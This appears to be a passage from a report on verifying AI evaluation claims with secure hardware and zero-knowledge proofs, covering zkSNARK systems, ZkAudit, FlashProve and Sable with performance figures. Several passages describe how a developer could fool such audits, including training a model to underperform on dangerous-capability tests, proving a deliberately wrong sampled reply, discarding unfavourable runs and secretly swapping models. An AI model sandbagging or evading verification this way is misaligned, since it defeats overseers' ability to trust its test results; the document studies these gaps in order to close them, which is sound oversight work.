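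*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes stronger hardware built specifically for checking claims about AI. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys. Anyone could inspect the design, which is meant to be secure enough for rival countries to trust. The second processor could certify that a model had scored below some limit on a test of dangerous capabilities without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce a rule, for example by stopping further training of a model that had crossed the limit.

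This is still a proposal, so overseers cannot use it yet. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security, and in May 2026 several organisations were still hiring engineers to build prototypes of verification systems. Better hardware would also not fix a flawed test. A developer could train its model to do badly on dangerous tasks when it recognises a test, and the device would then certify a low score. Petrie and colleagues think the device might be able to verify that no such training had taken place, but say this would be very difficult without exposing the developer's secrets.

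## Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation results

A developer can also prove a test score with mathematics alone, so that nobody has to trust a chip maker. The developer runs the test on its own computers and publishes a file that anyone can check. If the file passes the check, the developer almost certainly computed the score correctly, and outsiders learn nothing else about the model. In 2024 this worked only for very small models. In November 2026 Anthropic released a system that can do this for a model with 400 billion parameters, though slowly.

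### Commitments and proofs

A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. Suppose the developer of the invented virus test wants to commit to its score of 52 today and reveal it next month. The developer appends a long random number to the 52 and publishes a hash of the two together. If it hashed the score alone, anyone could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. Next month the developer reveals both numbers, and anyone can recompute the hash. The developer can't change the 52 to 45, because finding a random number that gives the same hash with 45 is practically impossible.

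A commitment to a model's weights works the same way, except that the developer never reveals the weights. The developer instead gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the committed weights is true and reveals nothing else.

A standard illustration of a zero-knowledge proof uses a red ball and a green ball, identical except in colour, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks which he did. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but never learns which one is red.

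To prove that it ran a long computation correctly, such as running a model, the developer writes the steps as equations and encodes them in polynomials, which are expressions such as *x*³ + 2*x*. Two different polynomials whose highest power is one million have the same value at no more than one million points, so a checker who picks a point at random from 10³⁰ possibilities will almost certainly catch a false polynomial without repeating the computation. Modern systems derive the random point from a hash of the developer's earlier commitments, so the developer can't choose it and the checker doesn't need to be present. A short proof of this kind is called a zkSNARK.

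### Proving a test score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, set out a general procedure for evaluations:

1. The developer converts the model into equations and publishes a hash of its weights. It also creates a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. It runs the model on a test set in the normal way. If the test set is private, the developer publishes a hash of that too.
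3. For each answer, it proves that the committed weights produced it.
4. It combines the proofs and publishes them with the score.
5. If a user later doubts which model produced a reply, the developer proves that the committed one did.

The fourth step determines how much outsiders learn. The developer can publish every answer with its proof, which takes the least computing. Outsiders can then look for problems that the overall score doesn't show, such as errors that mostly affect one group of people, but rivals can use the answers to train an imitation of the model. Alternatively, the developer can make a further proof that covers the marking and publish only the score. This takes more computing, and somebody has to check the marking code. Either way, outsiders learn the general type of model.

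South and colleagues tried the procedure on several small models:

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it | Proof size | Key for making proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network for reading digits | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 21 kB | 14 MB |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 15 kB | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.1 million | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
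| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

A language model needs a separate proof for each token it generates. If the virus test's 1,000 answers were each 500 tokens long, nanoGPT would need 500,000 proofs, which would take one machine 44 years. More machines could share the work, but memory was also a problem. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that EZKL, the software South and colleagues used, ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine while handling components much smaller than those of a useful language model.

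### ZkAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that covers training as well as testing. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example, uses a public source of random numbers to set the examples' order, and proves that it carried out each training step correctly. It then commits to the final weights. An auditor can propose any calculation on the data and weights, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof. This process reveals the model's architecture but keeps the data and weights secret.

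For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million parameters, proving one training step on one image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. The proof was about 9 kB and took 10 milliseconds to check. For a small recommender system, proving a step took 3 to 24 seconds and the proof was 4.6 kB.

These proofs work with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the model's arithmetic. On three image datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Cruder rounding used in earlier work would have lowered it by about 10 points.

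Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the price of several audits. Checking whether a recommender system was suppressing an item cost $0.42 with a margin of error of five percentage points, and $10.59 with a margin of one. Comparing 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's work cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, involved training a recommender twice to see how a change in its inputs affected its recommendations.

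An overseer might want to use this approach to check whether a developer had trained its model to fail tests for dangerous capabilities. But ZkAudit doesn't protect against a developer that manipulates the training data, so a developer could prove that it ran the training correctly even if it had manipulated the data.

### Proofs for large language models

Researchers made the method much faster over the next two years. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues built a system for language models the size of GPT-2. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that it took about 22 seconds per proof on an ordinary processor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. The same paper offers a check that takes only milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights.

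Proving time grows more slowly than model size. In tests for *zkLLMPoT* (2026), increasing the number of parameters 104-fold, to 13 billion, raised the proving time about eightfold, to 131 seconds for 512 tokens. Committing to the weights took roughly another two minutes per billion parameters.

Proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters are no longer "computationally prohibitive", the term *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) used in April. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really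 answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds when it handles requests in batches.

Solberg's own system, Sable, appeared in the same month:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Time to prove | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
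| Proof size | 19 MB per request | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

Sable suits open models because its proofs leak information. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would give away a closed model's weights.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures that can be used to estimate the time and storage needed to prove the virus test. If each question and answer fit into one 1,024-token request, FlashProve could prove all 1,000 in about 2.6 hours on one GPU, after a 39-minute commitment to the weights. The proofs would total 19 GB, and checking them one at a time would take a little under five hours, which an overseer could easily manage.

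However, FlashProve does not check random sampling, which lets a model give different answers to the same question. Normally it proves only the most likely next token, which is enough for a multiple-choice test. An optional setting covers whole replies but applies a looser rule, so a developer that wanted a low score might be able to generate several replies and prove a wrong one. If a model has a 65% chance of answering a question correctly, ten attempts will include at least one wrong answer 98.7% of the time. Sable prevents this by deriving the randomness from a number the client supplies. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a system that also covers random sampling and works with the ordinary software companies use to run their models.

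FlashProve and Sable also test a rounded version of the model. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in one test. For two other models, the rounded versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests. Even a difference that small could matter for a score close to a threshold.

Test length is a more serious limit. Some of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests let a model process 100 million tokens, thousands of times more than either system has covered in a single proof.

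### Proving only that a score is below a limit

Like an enclave, a proof can show that the virus model scored below 60% without revealing the 52%. The proof covers the whole calculation, including the comparison with the limit, but the only public result is "yes". *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) did this for a model's error on handwritten digits, with proofs that took about half a second to make. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It describes a proof that reveals whether a text was probably in a model's training data but keeps the underlying score private.

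A zero-knowledge proof may be the best compromise for a developer that would otherwise insist on method-only oversight. The overseer can review the questions, the marking rules and the limit, and then learn whether the model stayed below the limit.

One answer reveals fairly little. Of the 101 whole-number scores from 0 to 100, "below 60" leaves 60 possible. But each further answer can halve what remains, and since 2⁷ is 128, seven answers are always enough to find the exact score. For the virus model, the questions could go like this:

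| Is the score below… | Answer | Scores still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50? | No | 50–100 |
| 75? | Yes | 50–74 |
| 62? | Yes | 50–61 |
| 56? | Yes | 50–55 |
| 53? | Yes | 50–52 |
| 51? | No | 51–52 |
| 52? | No | 52 |

Answers given to different governments can together reveal a model's approximate score, even if nobody plans it. Suppose three governments require scores below 50, 55 and 60 on the same test, and the developer proves that its model meets the second and third limits but not the first. Anyone who compares the answers will know that the model scored between 50 and 54. Declining to answer wouldn't help the developer much, because people would assume it couldn't prove a lower score, as Grossman's buyer would.

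The parties should therefore agree on the limits before the test and allow no others for that model. Two limits are probably better than one. With limits of 40 and 60, the overseer could ask for an earlier retest of a model that scored between them, while rivals would learn only a 20-point range.

### Models prepared for the audit

A developer that knows the test questions in advance can pass a cryptographically perfect audit with a bad model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, using simple models that sort records into categories. They acted as a dishonest company that had seen the audit data before committing to its model, and prepared the training data accordingly. In one experiment, the resulting model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% on new data from the same source.

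The company in this experiment would not have had to fake any proof, because it did train the model on the data it committed to, and the model did get those answers right. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the trick. Luck and colleagues also made unfair models look fair, and preliminary experiments suggest that the approach works on neural networks.

They then examined nine published schemes for auditing models cryptographically and found six at least partly vulnerable, several of them because they let auditors use public test data.

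The remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor draws new questions at random. The developer then proves the model's score on those questions. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes this way will also do well on other questions of the same kind, within a margin that depends on the number of questions drawn. With 10,000 questions, the auditor can be at least 99.9% confident that the model's true error rate is at most four percentage points above the permitted level.

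The virus test has only 200 questions. By the same kind of calculation, its measured score could differ from the true score by almost ten points at 95% confidence, so a model that the developer has proved to score below 60% might have a true score close to 70%. Writing thousands of good virology questions would be expensive, and the auditor could safely use them only once, because the developer has to see the questions to make the proof.

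### What a valid proof leaves open

Fresh questions prevent a developer from preparing for a particular test, but other doubts remain. Some of them call for more cryptography and some for expert judgment:

| Remaining doubt | What would help |
|---|---|
| Does the test measure the danger? | Expert review of the questions. A commitment can't establish this. |
| Did the developer try hard enough to bring out the model's ability? | A commitment to the prompts and settings fixes what the developer did. An expert still has to judge whether it was enough. |
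| Did the developer discard other runs? | A public log of every commitment and test, with a proof due for each entry. |
| Is the committed model the one in use? | Proofs for randomly chosen replies. |

The virus model's refusals are an example of the second doubt. A valid proof, like an enclave's signature, can certify a misleading score of 52% if the marking rules count refusals as wrong answers. A method reviewer could prevent this without seeing a transcript by insisting beforehand that refusals be left out, which would make it impossible to prove a score below 60%.

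Without a log, a developer could make ten proofs and publish only the most favourable one. Repeating an identical test would not help the developer if the system fixed the random choices, as Sable does, but the developer could change the prompt or retrain the model slightly each time. A log would expose this if the auditor released new questions only after the developer had entered its model and prompts in the log. Any entry without a proof would then be easy to notice, like a registered drug trial without results.

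To check which model is in use, outsiders can challenge the developer to prove that some of its replies came from the model it claims to use. If it secretly uses another model for 1% of requests, challenging 300 replies at random gives outsiders a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one reply from the other model. FlashProve could make 300 proofs in less than an hour. The developer can answer customers immediately and make the proofs afterwards, an approach that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove".

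These challenges work only for models that outsiders can use, not for internal models that the developer has never committed to. Testers may also need a version without safeguards, but retraining the model to remove them changes its weights and therefore its commitment. The developer would then need a further proof that the retrained version came from the original, perhaps using an approach like ZkAudit's.

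### Proofs compared with enclaves

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 1% to 40% slower in recent GPU tests | About 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time with FlashProve |
| Whom or what to trust | The chip maker, and whoever can physically reach the machine | The cryptography and the checking software |
| Can hide the questions from the developer | Yes | No |
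| Works with the model's normal arithmetic | Yes | Usually not |

The extra computing is practical for an occasional test but not for every reply to a customer. The need to hide the test questions is a stronger reason to choose an enclave, because a zero-knowledge proof protects only the secrets of the party that produces it.

Proofs suit parties that don't trust the same chip maker, such as rival governments, better. FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic says should also withstand quantum computers (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Anthropic wants this kind of proof to help check compliance with any agreed limits on the pace of AI development.

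The checking software can still contain mistakes. FlashProve has a slow checking program, which its developers proved correct by computer, and a fast one for everyday use. Both programs gave the same result on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the published paper, the computer-checked protocol and the working code match. An overseer would need experts to compare all three before relying on a proof.
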